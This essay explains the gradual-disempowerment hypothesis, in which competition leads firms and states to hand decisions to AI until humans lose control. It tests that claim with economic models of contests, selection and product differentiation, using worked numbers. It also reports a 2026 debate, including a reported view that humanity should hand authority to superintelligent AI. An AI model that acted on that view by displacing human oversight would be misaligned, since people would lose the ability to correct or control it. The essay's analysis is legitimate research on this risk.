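# Winner-take-all and niche-sustaining competition in models of AI-driven human disempowerment

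## What is the argument that competition will push humans out of control?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could slowly lose control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI) through many ordinary decisions to let AI do what people used to do. In this scenario, companies, ministries and households adopt AI because it is cheaper or better at the job, until people no longer play a large enough part in running things to change course. No one has to seize power, whereas older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly describe a takeover in which a very capable system, or a group of them, outwits people and seizes power quickly.

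Much of the argument that AI will disempower humans depends on competition. Suppose one company keeps people in charge while its rivals hand their decisions to AI. If the rivals do better, and companies that do worse go out of business, human control disappears from that industry regardless of what anyone in it would have preferred. The argument depends on how markets work as much as on AI, and it holds only in some markets.

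### The argument step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which gave the hypothesis its name, begins by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems have needed people in order to function, so whoever ran them had a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, does badly when its workers are sick or in revolt. The paper argues that institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because thriving economies, states and cultures required human participation.

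Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost every social function, including decision making, art and companionship as well as ordinary labor. Institutions would then no longer need people, and would lose their built-in reason to look after them. In one of their examples, a state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens representation. People's explicit control over institutions would weaken too, since a consumer without a wage has little spending to withhold.

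Competition then puts decision-makers at every level under pressure to reduce human involvement, and firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that let AI systems decide. Kulveit and colleagues write, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people noticed this and tried to stop it, resistance in one part of society would meet pressure from the others. A public that wants to protect human jobs would turn to the law or to shared attitudes, but companies that profit from replacing people have a strong incentive to spend money on changing both, and success gives them more money to spend. Over time, the researchers argue, the loss of human control becomes effectively irreversible. This could happen without any AI system scheming or disobeying, so making each system follow its designers' intentions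 would not be enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in *Position*, the version of their paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

In this argument, disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form from an absolute one. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but their share of influence shrinks. This could happen if a population's income doubled while the rest of the economy grew a hundredfold. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure basic needs, for instance because AI-controlled companies outbid them for land and energy. The two outcomes differ greatly, and an argument that establishes the relative form does not by itself establish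 the absolute one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI or a temporary handover of decisions is not enough.

### Delegation and oversight in one firm

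An imaginary family-owned flour mill shows what handing over control would look like in practice. Its important decisions are when to buy wheat, what to charge, whom to hire and which customers to serve. If the manager uses an AI system to forecast wheat prices and then decides whether to buy, the mill is a human-run producer, meaning an organization in which people make the important decisions, even if they use AI as a tool.

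Now the family lets the system place the orders itself. This is delegation, which means handing an AI system a decision and not only a task. Human oversight means that people review the AI system's decisions and can change or stop them. The mill still has it if the manager looks through the orders each morning and can cancel any of them. If the system later takes over pricing, hiring and every other consequential decision, the mill becomes an AI-run producer. The family may still own every share, because the term refers to who makes the decisions.

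The boundaries are blurry in practice. A manager who clicks through four hundred orders before breakfast has the power to stop a bad one but can hardly pay enough attention to catch it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem grows with time, because long use of AI systems wears down the mental skills that reliable oversight requires. Their position paper applies earlier work on automation to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), so it gives a reason to expect the decline but doesn't measure how fast it would happen at a place like the mill.

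A family that cares only about profit will keep a manager to oversee the system's orders as long as this saves the mill more money than it costs. The costs are the manager's salary, the losses when wheat prices move while an order waits for approval, and the profit missed when the manager cancels a good order. The savings come from the occasional disastrous order that the manager catches. The worry is about what happens once the system is so reliable that oversight costs more than it saves.

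The family has the right to take back its decisions at any time, so the mill's delegation would not count as permanent disempowerment under the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Competition could change that by making the right too expensive to use. If every rival has cut its costs by delegating, a return to human decisions might bankrupt the mill.

### Two claims inside the competitive step

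The competitive step combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The performance claim is that AI-run producers will do better than human-run ones, because they are cheaper or quicker or make better decisions. The survival claim is that a producer that does somewhat worse than its rivals cannot stay in business.

Arguments about AI tend to focus on performance. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues that corporate boards and other human overseers remain essential only while humans are better than AI, or at least competitive with it, at the tasks in question, including monitoring itself. It therefore treats the erosion of oversight as "just a matter of time". The timing is debatable, and AI systems may never be better at everything a board does. But even if they do outperform humans at all of these tasks, it doesn't follow that human-run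 businesses will close.

That requires the survival claim, which usually gets much less defense. Kulveit and colleagues assert it for every kind of organization at once in their sentence about displacement. Economists have built versions of it into formal models. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms choosing how much work to automate and concludes that none can afford to hold back. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) includes a case in which human-only firms vanish once AI production becomes cheaper. Other writers reach a similar conclusion by analogy with natural selection. How far a producer can fall behind and still survive depends on who its customers are, as placing the mill in two quite different markets will show.

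Suppose first that the mill sells standard white flour to industrial bakeries, which buy the cheapest flour that meets their specification. The human-run mill can produce a kilogram for 42 cents, and an AI-run rival can do it for 40. The cost gap, the amount by which the human-run producer's unit cost exceeds its rival's, is 2 cents, or 5 percent. The rival can charge 41 cents and make a profit. If the mill matches that price, it loses a cent on every kilogram. If it charges 42 cents, a bakery that buys a thousand tonnes a year can save $10,000 by switching to the rival. If the rival has the capacity to supply everyone, the mill loses all of its customers. The same would happen with a gap of 1 percent, though the rival's margin would be thinner. This is winner-take-all competition, in which a small advantage in performance brings most or all of the reward, or decides who survives. The survival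 claim is correct in such a market.

The same mill, with the same costs, might instead sell to a hundred small bakeries and restaurants. Some want flour from a local variety of wheat. Others have recipes that work with this flour and would rather not test a new one, and a few like that the miller delivers on Sundays. Economists call this product differentiation, meaning differences between products that lead some buyers to prefer one even at a higher price. If the rival charges 41 cents a kilogram and the mill charges 45, customers who value the difference at less than four cents leave and the others stay. If thirty stay and their orders cover the rent and wages, the mill has a niche, which is a set of buyers, resources or conditions in which a competitor that is weaker overall can still sustain itself. If the cost gap widened, the mill would lose more of the thirty, perhaps eventually too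 many to survive, but one extra cent would not drive them all away.

The size of the AI advantage therefore matters more among the small bakeries than among the industrial ones, where it is enough to know that the AI-run mill is cheaper. Predicting whether a human-run mill can survive by selling to small bakeries also requires knowing how much cheaper its rival is, how many buyers care about the difference and how strongly, and the human-run mill's fixed monthly costs. All of these numbers can change, and an AI-run rival might learn to offer local wheat and Sunday deliveries too. Even if a country were full of human-run mills, AI systems could still run its treasury, so the mills' survival would answer only part of the question of whether humans stay in control.

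### Pressures other than competition

Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons other than rivalry between firms. One is scale, since a good wheat buyer takes years to train, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers allow. They expect regulation to lag behind the technology. They also expect people and institutions to invest less in human skills once they believe that AI will soon make those skills redundant. People would then become worse at the work, which would make replacing them look wiser than it was.

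So refuting the survival claim would not refute the whole argument. It is harder to say how much would remain, because these other pressures are partly linked to competition. Cheap copying hurts the human-run mill mainly by letting its rival cut costs and grow fast. Weak regulation removes a restraint but doesn't itself push humans out of control. The decline in skills seems the most independent of competition, since a mill with thirty loyal bakeries will still end up delegating if no young person has learned to buy wheat. But people would have a reason to learn if they expected human-run producers to last, so the decline depends partly on how they expect competition to turn out.

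Organizations without market rivals can also delegate simply to save money. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might go in institutions that use very advanced AI to allocate resources. Human deliberation is slow next to an algorithm and shows up as a cost, so the institution cuts it. The officials lose practice, and after a while they are no longer able to contest what the system does. A ministry has no competitor that could bankrupt it, and the survival claim plays no part in this route. What the route does require is that officials, and the people they answer to, judge deliberation mainly by its speed and cost. (States do face rival states, which brings competition back in a different form.)

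### The debate in late 2026

Academic critics have criticized the argument's picture of society more than its economics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls gradual scenarios technologically deterministic, and takes Kulveit and colleagues as one of two main examples. Jedlička objects that all the feedback in these scenarios makes the danger worse, and that society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although the history of technology is full of organized conflict. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider resistance and give a reason it might fail, though only briefly. But Jedlička is right that a backlash could redirect the process well before it ran its course. That would be possible even in a market where the cheapest seller won every sale, because a law can bind all the sellers at once.

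By then the backlash had begun. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented gradual disempowerment to a general audience. The next month *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described an employee of a large AI company who disliked the prospect of rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the AI developer OpenAI, calls this attitude the "silent consensus" in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on a lecture he gave at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said at the lecture that people in the industry hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

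Top executives then joined the dispute publicly. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, another leading developer, believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They argue that if AI prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing to let it decide starts to look irrational, a reason that has little to do with competition. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both defended human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes Amodei as demanding that AI stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and also reports the view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy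 or self-determination.

A single firm or state can live by that principle only if it can survive some loss of efficiency, and the participants implicitly disagree about whether it can. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz 2026), a review of the dispute, concludes that every proposed alternative to AI control is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. It also quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who says that embracing advanced AI has been the best predictor of success for any organization in recent decades, and that organizations converge on giving more of themselves to it whatever their original goals.

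Ball replies to such fatalism that AI has displaced fewer workers than expected. Someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago, told what AI can do today, would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. This is fair evidence about the speed of displacement but weaker evidence about control, since a company can keep its whole staff and still delegate the decisions that matter to AI. Ball also conceded in the lecture that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, many basic tenets of liberalism may have to be abandoned. The concession is much larger if "beat" means that the human companies close than if it means only that the AI companies earn more.

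## When does a small advantage decide who survives?

Whether a human-run producer can fall behind and stay in business depends on how a difference in performance affects rewards. Economists have several models of this, which can all be illustrated with two firms that make equally good recorded language lessons. An hour of lessons costs the human-run firm $110 to produce and the AI-run firm $100, a gap of $10, or 10 percent of the AI-run firm's cost. How much this gap matters depends on selection intensity, which is how strongly a given difference in performance changes a competitor's chance of surviving or growing.

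### Rewards that depend on rank

Suppose a school district gives a $1 million contract to whichever firm produces a trial batch more cheaply. The winner gets the same money whether it wins by ten cents an hour or by ten dollars. This is a rank-order tournament, a model developed in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) to explain pay inside companies. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills are about the same as the day before. Lazear and Rosen treat the raise as a prize that motivates people to work hard while they are still in junior positions.

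In the model, each contestant's result is skill plus luck. The more skilled contestant wins unless the other's luck is better by more than the difference in skill. The first contestant's chance of winning is G(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two skill levels and G(z) is the probability that the difference in luck is smaller than z. In the example, luck moves each firm's cost above or below its average, as when a presenter falls ill or a script needs no revision. Suppose the AI-run firm's average cost is $10 lower and each firm's cost follows a normal curve. If the standard deviation is $50, the AI-run firm wins the contract 56 percent of the time. With the same $10 gap, it wins 76 percent of the time if the standard deviation is $10, and 99 percent if it is $3.

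A small improvement is also worth more when luck matters less. In equilibrium, contestants invest in skill until the cost of a little more equals (W₁ − W₂) × g(0), where W₁ and W₂ are the winner's and loser's prizes and g(0) is the rate at which extra skill raises the chance of winning between evenly matched contestants. For two equal firms competing for the $1 million contract, cutting costs by $1 an hour adds about $28,000 in expected revenue when the standard deviation of luck is $10, and about $93,000 when it is $3. The reduction in luck therefore more than triples a firm's incentive to delegate a decision that would save it $1 an hour, even if the firm has never lost a contract.

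A firm can lose a tournament and stay in business. A firm that wins 24 of the 100 small contracts on offer each year may do well, but a firm with a 24 percent chance at the only contract in its market will probably fail soon. Lazear and Rosen also point out that contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor. The human-run firm would have little reason to keep preparing bids that succeed one time in a hundred.

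### Contests of varying decisiveness

A simpler formula reduces the role of luck to a single number. Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, a reprint of a paper from 1980, deals with people who spend money to win a privilege such as a license. If the two sides' efforts are x and y, the chance that the side with effort x wins is

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

and r sets how decisive the contest is. As Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, explain, the contest becomes a pure lottery as r approaches zero, and as r grows without limit the side with the greater effort wins for certain.

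If both firms spend the same amount on a bid, the AI-run firm gets 10 percent more for its money, so we can treat each firm's effectiveness as the inverse of its cost. The AI-run firm then wins about 52 percent of contests at r = 1, 72 percent at r = 10 and 99 percent at r = 50.

These figures take the firms' efforts as given. When firms choose how much to spend, a more decisive contest also draws more spending. Two equal firms competing for $1 million would each spend $250,000 at r = 1. At r = 2, each would spend $500,000, so their combined spending would equal the prize. Tullock objected to other writers' assumption that competitors always spend as much as the prize is worth.

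Jia and colleagues show that Tullock's formula and the tournament both follow from comparing two performances that combine effort with luck, and that they differ only in how luck combines with effort and how it is distributed. They also describe a version, used for lawsuits and political campaigns, that gives one side an edge by multiplying its term in the formula by a weight. A human-run firm might have such an edge if it had a better reputation. To have even odds against the cheaper rival, it would need a weight of 1.1 at r = 1, about 2.6 at r = 10 and about 117 at r = 50. In a very decisive contest, then, even a large advantage in something other than cost may not make up for a small disadvantage in cost.

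### Markets that one seller can serve alone

An official decided that the winner of the school district's tournament would get everything, but buyers can produce the same result without such a rule. Sherwin Rosen, who co-developed the tournament model, described how in "The Economics of Superstars", also from 1981. For this to happen, a seller must be able to serve many more customers at little extra cost, as a singer can by making a recording. Buyers must also find that more of a worse product doesn't make up for a better one, as when hearing two mediocre singers is no substitute for hearing an excellent one.

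Suppose an AI-run firm and a human-run firm each spend $11,000 to produce an online course. The AI-run firm produces 110 hours of lessons, and the human-run firm produces 100 hours of the same material. A million learners each want one course and value it at $1 per hour of lessons. The AI-run firm can charge just under $10 and win every learner even if the human-run firm gives its course away. It then takes in almost $10 million and its rival takes in nothing, although it produced only 10 percent more lessons for the same money.

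The result changes if each firm can teach only half a million people, perhaps because every learner needs a live tutor. Half of the learners then have to use the human-run firm, which can stay open by charging $10 less than its rival.

Robert Frank and Philip Cook extended the argument beyond entertainment in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). They argued that such markets had spread to many professions, and that too many people enter them hoping to win.

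Economists disagree about whether the best performers win. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) attributes to Rosen the view that superstars are more talented than their less successful rivals, though by far less than the difference in success suggests. Adler's own theory is that stars can emerge among equally talented artists, because people enjoy art more when they know it well and can discuss it with others who do. On that view, an early lead in popularity may matter more than quality. A human-run firm whose course everyone already knows could keep the whole market against a slightly better AI-run rival, at least for a while. Human-run firms would find it just as hard to win back a market from an AI-run firm that had become the star.

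### Small advantages over many rounds

Most firms compete repeatedly, and a small advantage can accumulate. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, describes how. Imagine many lesson firms of each type. In every period the sales of each type are multiplied by e^(b × performance), where e is about 2.718 and b is the selection intensity. Dividing one type's sales by the other's leaves only the difference in performance, so the ratio between them, or the odds, changes each period by a factor of

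e^(b × gap)

in favor of the better type. With costs of $110 and $100 the gap is 0.1. If the two types start with equal shares of the market, the human-run firms' share develops as follows.

| Selection intensity (b) | Share after 50 periods | Share after 500 periods | Periods until the share is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 38% | about 4,600 |
| 0.1 | 38% | under 1% | about 460 |
| 1 | under 1% | practically zero | about 46 |

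If a period is a year, the last two rows correspond to one working lifetime and several centuries. The slower decline would leave much more time for laws or attitudes to change. But human-run firms are eventually eliminated in every row. When the goods are identical and the gap lasts, weak selection only delays that outcome, so an argument that human-run firms will last indefinitely has to rest on something else.

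Fifty periods of competition at b = 1 have nearly the same effect as one contest at r = 50, because both raise the AI-run firm's small advantage to about the fiftieth power. A small advantage can therefore have little effect in any given year and still decide who survives in the long run.

The model doesn't specify why the better type grows. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), it grows through reinvestment. Firms in the paper's main model can't borrow or sell shares, so each can produce only as much as its past revenue can pay for. Blume and Easley prove that an owner's share of total business capital shrinks toward zero if the owner's return on investment, adjusted for patience, stays far enough below a rival's for long enough. If lessons sell at the same price whoever makes them, the human-run firm earns about 9 percent less revenue per dollar spent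 on production than the AI-run firm. If both reinvest the same fraction of their revenue, the human-run firm falls behind by that much every period, which is close to the b = 1 row of the table.

A less efficient firm can survive if its owners are more patient and so reinvest a larger share of revenue. Suppose the human-run firm's owners reinvest 99 cents of every dollar of revenue and the AI-run firm's owners reinvest 90. At a price of $111.11 an hour, the human-run firm reinvests $110 for each hour it sells and the AI-run firm reinvests $100. Each amount is exactly what that firm needs to produce another hour, so both can continue indefinitely. The human-run firm's owners keep $1.11 an hour, while the AI-run firm's owners keep $11.11. A family that cares more about its firm than about its income might accept that, but the arrangement fails if the AI-run firm's owners start reinvesting as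 large a share, or if outside investors notice that firm's higher returns and pay for it to expand.

A steady supply of new human-run firms would also prevent elimination. Suppose that in each period new human-run firms capture 0.5 percent of the AI-run firms' sales, perhaps because some people will always want to start a business and run it themselves. The human-run share then settles where these gains balance the losses to cheaper rivals, at about 5 percent of the market when b = 1 and about 50 percent when b = 0.1. Weak selection only delays elimination when no new human-run firms enter, but with steady entry it can leave them with half the market instead of a small share. Individual human-run firms would still fail, and someone would have to keep paying for new ones.

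The human-run firm might also close the cost gap by using AI as a tool. If that cut its cost to $103, its share would take about 150 periods to fall to 1 percent at b = 1. At $100, its share would stop falling. The firm could also stay open by differentiating its product, though the goods would then no longer be identical.

### Do markets select the efficient at all?

Economists have argued since the 1950s over whether competition weeds out inefficient firms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared competition to natural selection but concluded only that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which nobody tries hard.

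Under Alchian's criterion, a less efficient firm can survive. If an hour of lessons sells for $115, the human-run firm earns $5 on each and stays in business, even though its AI-run rival earns $15. It loses money only if the price drops below $110. If the lessons are identical, that happens once AI-run firms have grown enough to serve all the buyers themselves. The human-run firm's survival therefore depends on how fast AI-run firms can expand, as well as on their costs.

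Alchian also gives luck a large role, and borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, although the game takes no skill. Some businesses may have lasted a century through luck too. So if a few human-run firms outlast their rivals by decades, that would be weak evidence that human control is no handicap.

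Milton Friedman made a much stronger claim in 1953, in a passage that Blume and Easley quote. He argued that a business that behaves as if it were maximizing its returns prospers and grows, while one that doesn't tends to lose resources and can continue only if someone adds more from outside. Friedman wanted to justify economists' common assumption that firms maximize profit. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a firm whose human oversight costs more than it saves will need a subsidy to survive.

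Sidney Winter replied in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). According to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), Winter tried to identify the circumstances in which selection could favor maximizers. At least two of them matter for the lesson firms. The firms must keep doing whatever made them succeed, because no advantage accumulates if each type is cheaper in alternate years. Success must also lead to growth, which it won't if the AI-run firm's owners spend all their profits instead of reinvesting them.

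Later work found further exceptions. As firms grow, they change prices, which can change which firm is more profitable. Blume and Easley construct economies in which the relative profitability of firms never stops shifting. In the lesson market, rapid growth among AI-run firms might drive up the price of computing until the human-run firm was cheaper again, so the $110 and $100 figures would be temporary. In some of Blume and Easley's other examples, investors with mistaken beliefs grow richer and go on funding badly run firms indefinitely. That could help human-run firms if investors are sentimental about them, but investors who overrate AI could also keep inferior AI-run firms in business.

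Maximizing profit is also different from maximizing the chance of survival. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of this research, describes a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which owners who maximize the value of their dividends keep only limited reserves in the firm, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. A cautious human-run firm with larger reserves could outlast such a rival, but it would still face later AI-run firms, some of which might also be cautious.

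The survey concludes that selection works roughly as the early writers supposed in some economies and fails in others. Most of the failures offer human-run producers little reassurance, because the conditions that cause them don't particularly favor humans. These failures arise when the ranking of firms keeps changing, when investors misjudge that ranking, or when owners drain their firms of cash. Blume and Easley's theorem supports the pessimists when goods are identical, the cost gap lasts, and both firms reinvest at the same rate.

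### Imitation and elimination

Human-run firms can also become rarer without any of them closing. If the lesson firm's owners see their AI-run rival prospering, they may hand over pricing and hiring to an AI system, so that the firm stays in business but is no longer run by humans.

Alchian distinguishes elimination from imitation. Elimination doesn't require any firm to change. If wages rise and no employer adjusts its workforce, the average firm will still end up using less labor, because firms that use a lot of it have higher costs and are more likely to fail. In imitation, firms copy whatever successful firms have in common. Alchian thinks uncertainty makes this attractive, since managers who can't work out the best policy can do what seems to have worked for others. Copying also protects them from blame, because a mistake made by following convention is easier to excuse than an original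 one.

Delegation to AI can spread by imitation even if it gives firms no real advantage. If a few AI-run firms prosper by luck, others may copy their delegation along with everything else they do, even where it raises costs. Imitation can also be much faster than elimination, because a manager can change a policy in a week, whereas a firm with savings can survive losses for years.

If firms compare themselves with randomly chosen rivals and switch with a probability that rises with the gap in performance, the shares of the two types follow much the same curve as in replicator dynamics. We therefore can't tell from a falling human-run share whether firms are closing or converting. Kulveit and colleagues' sentence about resisters being displaced describes elimination, but the OpenAI employee's remark that organizations converge on giving more of themselves to AI could describe elimination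 or conversion.

The owners' wishes matter more under imitation. While the human-run firm still covers its costs, its owners can decline to copy a more profitable AI-run rival, or copy its cheaper production methods but keep making the decisions themselves. Once the price of an hour of lessons falls to $105, they lose $5 on every hour they sell and can refuse only while their savings last.

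## When can a higher-cost human-run producer stay in business?

A lasting cost gap usually drives out the human-run firm when both firms sell identical lessons, but product differentiation could let the human-run firm stay in business permanently. In one of the two standard economic models of differentiated products, its survival depends on how many dollars cheaper the AI-run firm is, and in the other on how many times cheaper. The choice of model hardly matters if the human-run firm's costs are $110 and the AI-run firm's are $100, but it matters a lot if AI makes lessons nearly free.

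### Two firms and a range of tastes

*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) observes that a shop that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Others stay because they live nearby, like how the owner does business or belong to the owner's church. Hotelling's model places buyers evenly along a street with two shops. Each buys one unit from whichever shop is cheaper, including the cost of the trip. The street can also represent taste, as with cider that ranges from sweet to sour.

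For language lessons, the street has length 1 and runs from pure grammar drills at one end to pure conversation at the other. The AI-run firm sells drills, the human-run firm sells conversation, and every learner buys one hour. A learner dislikes a course at distance d from their ideal as much as paying an extra t × d dollars, so t is the discount that would persuade someone who wants only conversation to accept only drills.

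A learner at distance x from the AI-run end is indifferent between the firms when

p_A + t·x = p_H + t·(1 − x)

where p_A and p_H are the AI-run and human-run firms' prices. Everyone further along the street buys from the human-run firm, whose share is therefore 1/2 − (p_H − p_A)/(2t). Each firm then sets the price that maximizes its own profit given the other's price. The human-run firm's best price is (110 + p_A + t)/2 and the AI-run firm's is (100 + p_H + t)/2. When both conditions hold, the prices differ by only a third of the cost gap, because the human-run firm accepts a thinner margin and the AI-run firm takes a fatter one. The human-run firm's share is

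1/2 − gap/(6t)

and it survives only if the gap is less than 3t. Matsumura and Matsushima (2008), in *Cost differentials and mixed strategy equilibria in a Hotelling model*, obtain the same share for firms at opposite ends. With a gap of $10, the results are as follows.

| t | Human-run price | AI-run price | Human-run share | Human-run profit per 100 learners in the market, before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
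| $20 | $126.67 | $123.33 | 42% | $694 |
| $5 | $111.67 | $108.33 | 17% | $28 |
| $3 | – | $107.00 | 0% | $0 |

At t = 3, the AI-run firm sets its price just low enough to attract even the customer who most values conversation, who would have to pay at least $110 for the human-run course. The human-run firm's profit also falls faster than its market share. At t = 5, it has a third of the customers it would have with equal costs, but only a ninth of the profit. If it has rent to pay, it will probably close well before it loses its last customer.

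### More rivals, and rivals that copy

The human-run firm survives partly because the AI-run firm puts profit ahead of market share. At t = 5, the AI-run firm could win every learner and still make money, but it forgoes 17 percent of them because attracting them would mean cutting its price for everyone else.

That protection disappears if several AI-run firms sell the same grammar drills and compete the price down to $100. The human-run firm then survives only if the gap is less than t, rather than 3t. At t = 20 its share drops from 42 percent to 12.5 percent, and at t = 5 it has no customers. The number of AI-run competitors can therefore matter as much as their costs.

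The AI-run firm might also start teaching conversation. Hotelling thought that sellers tend to crowd together. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that his argument fails, because no stable pair of prices exists when the sellers are too close. In the paper's version of the model, buyers' travel costs rise with the square of the distance, and two equally efficient firms choose opposite ends of the street to avoid a price war.

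Matsumura and Matsushima found that a large enough cost gap gives the lower-cost firm a reason to copy its rival. If the AI-run firm copies the conversation course exactly, it can charge just under $110 and win every learner, for a profit of about $10 each. At t = 20, it earns more by sticking to drills, which bring in $13.61 per learner in the market. At t = 5, drills bring in only $6.94, so copying is the better choice. Copying is more profitable when the cost gap exceeds about 0.8t, which for a $10 gap means when t is below about 12.

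The human-run firm always does best as far from its rival as possible, so above that point the two firms have no stable pair of positions. Matsumura and Matsushima describe an equilibrium in which each firm picks an end at random, and half the time the higher-cost firm is at the same end as its rival and earns nothing. They suggest that some small firms that fail to find a niche may just be unlucky. The human-run firm's 17 percent share at t = 5 is therefore safe only if something prevents its rival from teaching conversation equally well.

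### Buyers who divide a budget among many products

Hotelling's learners each buy one hour whatever it costs. *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (Dixit and Stiglitz, 1977) introduced a model in which buyers spread their spending over many varieties and buy more of the cheaper ones. The model can describe one person who likes variety or a population whose members like different things.

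The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between varieties. If one course becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to another, the quantity sold falls by about σ percent relative to the other course. Each firm's most profitable price is σ/(σ − 1) times its unit cost, a markup of 33 percent at σ = 4 and 2 percent at σ = 50. Since all firms use the same markup, their prices are in the same ratio as their costs, and

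human-run revenue ÷ AI-run revenue = (110/100)^(1 − σ)

The human-run firm's revenue is about 75 percent of an AI-run rival's at σ = 4 and about 1 percent at σ = 50.

This formula never reaches zero. A higher-cost firm always sells something, so a firm with no overheads could carry on forever. Melitz (2003), in *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity*, therefore makes survival depend on fixed costs, which a firm pays however little it sells. For the lesson firm these might be the studio rent and the accountant. After unit costs, a fraction 1/σ of revenue remains, so a firm with fixed costs f stays open only if

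revenue ≥ σ × f

With fixed costs of $100,000 a year, the human-run firm needs annual sales of $400,000 to break even at σ = 4 and $5 million at σ = 50. Buyers who switch easily therefore both reduce a higher-cost firm's sales and raise the sales it needs to break even.

### Who else can enter

Whether the human-run firm reaches $400,000 in annual sales depends on how many other firms share the market. In Dixit and Stiglitz's model, firms keep entering until the next one would make a loss. If anyone can open an AI-run firm that offers a new variety of lesson, with a unit cost of $100 and annual fixed costs of $100,000, then at σ = 4 entry continues until each AI-run firm sells about $400,000 a year and breaks even. The human-run firm then sells about $300,000 and loses $25,000 a year. To survive, it would have to cut its annual fixed costs to $75,000.

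With unlimited entry and equal fixed costs, any lasting cost gap drives the higher-cost firm out of business, even though every firm sells a different product. Product differentiation protects a higher-cost firm only if something also limits the number of lower-cost firms.

In Melitz's model, the cost and risk of starting a firm limit how far competition drives out less productive firms. Founders make an investment they can't recover before they learn how productive their firm will be. The least productive firms close immediately, and the rest must earn enough on average to justify the initial risk. Because profits stay that high, some firms can cover their fixed costs even though they are less productive than the best.

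Suppose each AI-run firm has to earn an extra $50,000 a year to justify its start-up investment. New AI-run firms now stop entering when sales per AI-run firm fall to $600,000 a year. The human-run firm sells about $450,000, which leaves it almost $13,000 a year after fixed costs. That is enough to keep an existing firm open but not to justify a similar investment in a new one, so human-run firms would still become rarer as old ones closed for other reasons.

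AI could shrink this margin. A company that copies an AI system already running a successful firm needs to spend less and learn less than a founder who hires a new team. If start-up costs fell from $50,000 a year to $20,000, the human-run firm in the example would lose money.

A human-run firm may close even if its customers would together have paid enough to save it, because a firm that charges everyone the same price can't collect all that its most devoted customers would pay. Dixit and Stiglitz found that markets are biased against costly products that a few people want intensely, and gave opera as an example. Lancaster explains in *The Economics of Product Variety* (1990) that even small economies of scale prevent a market from supplying every variety people want. Memberships or donations could save some human-run firms by collecting more from the people who care most.

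### If the AI-run firm's cost falls to $10

Now suppose the AI-run firm's unit cost falls to $10 while the human-run firm's stays at $110. With this $100 gap, the human-run firm survives in Hotelling's model only if t is above about 33. At t = 20, it starts with 42 percent of the market and loses its last customer when its rival's cost falls to $50. In the Dixit–Stiglitz model at σ = 4, the human-run firm keeps some customers but takes in only 75 cents for every $1,000 its rival takes in.

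The models' predictions differ more clearly when buyers have stronger preferences. The table shows the human-run share of hours sold in Hotelling's model at t = 40. For the Dixit–Stiglitz model, it shows the human-run share of spending at σ = 2 with equal numbers of human-run and AI-run varieties.

| AI-run unit cost | Hotelling, t = 40 | Dixit–Stiglitz, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 46% | 48% |
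| $10 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| $1 | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| $0.10 | 4.2% | 0.09% |

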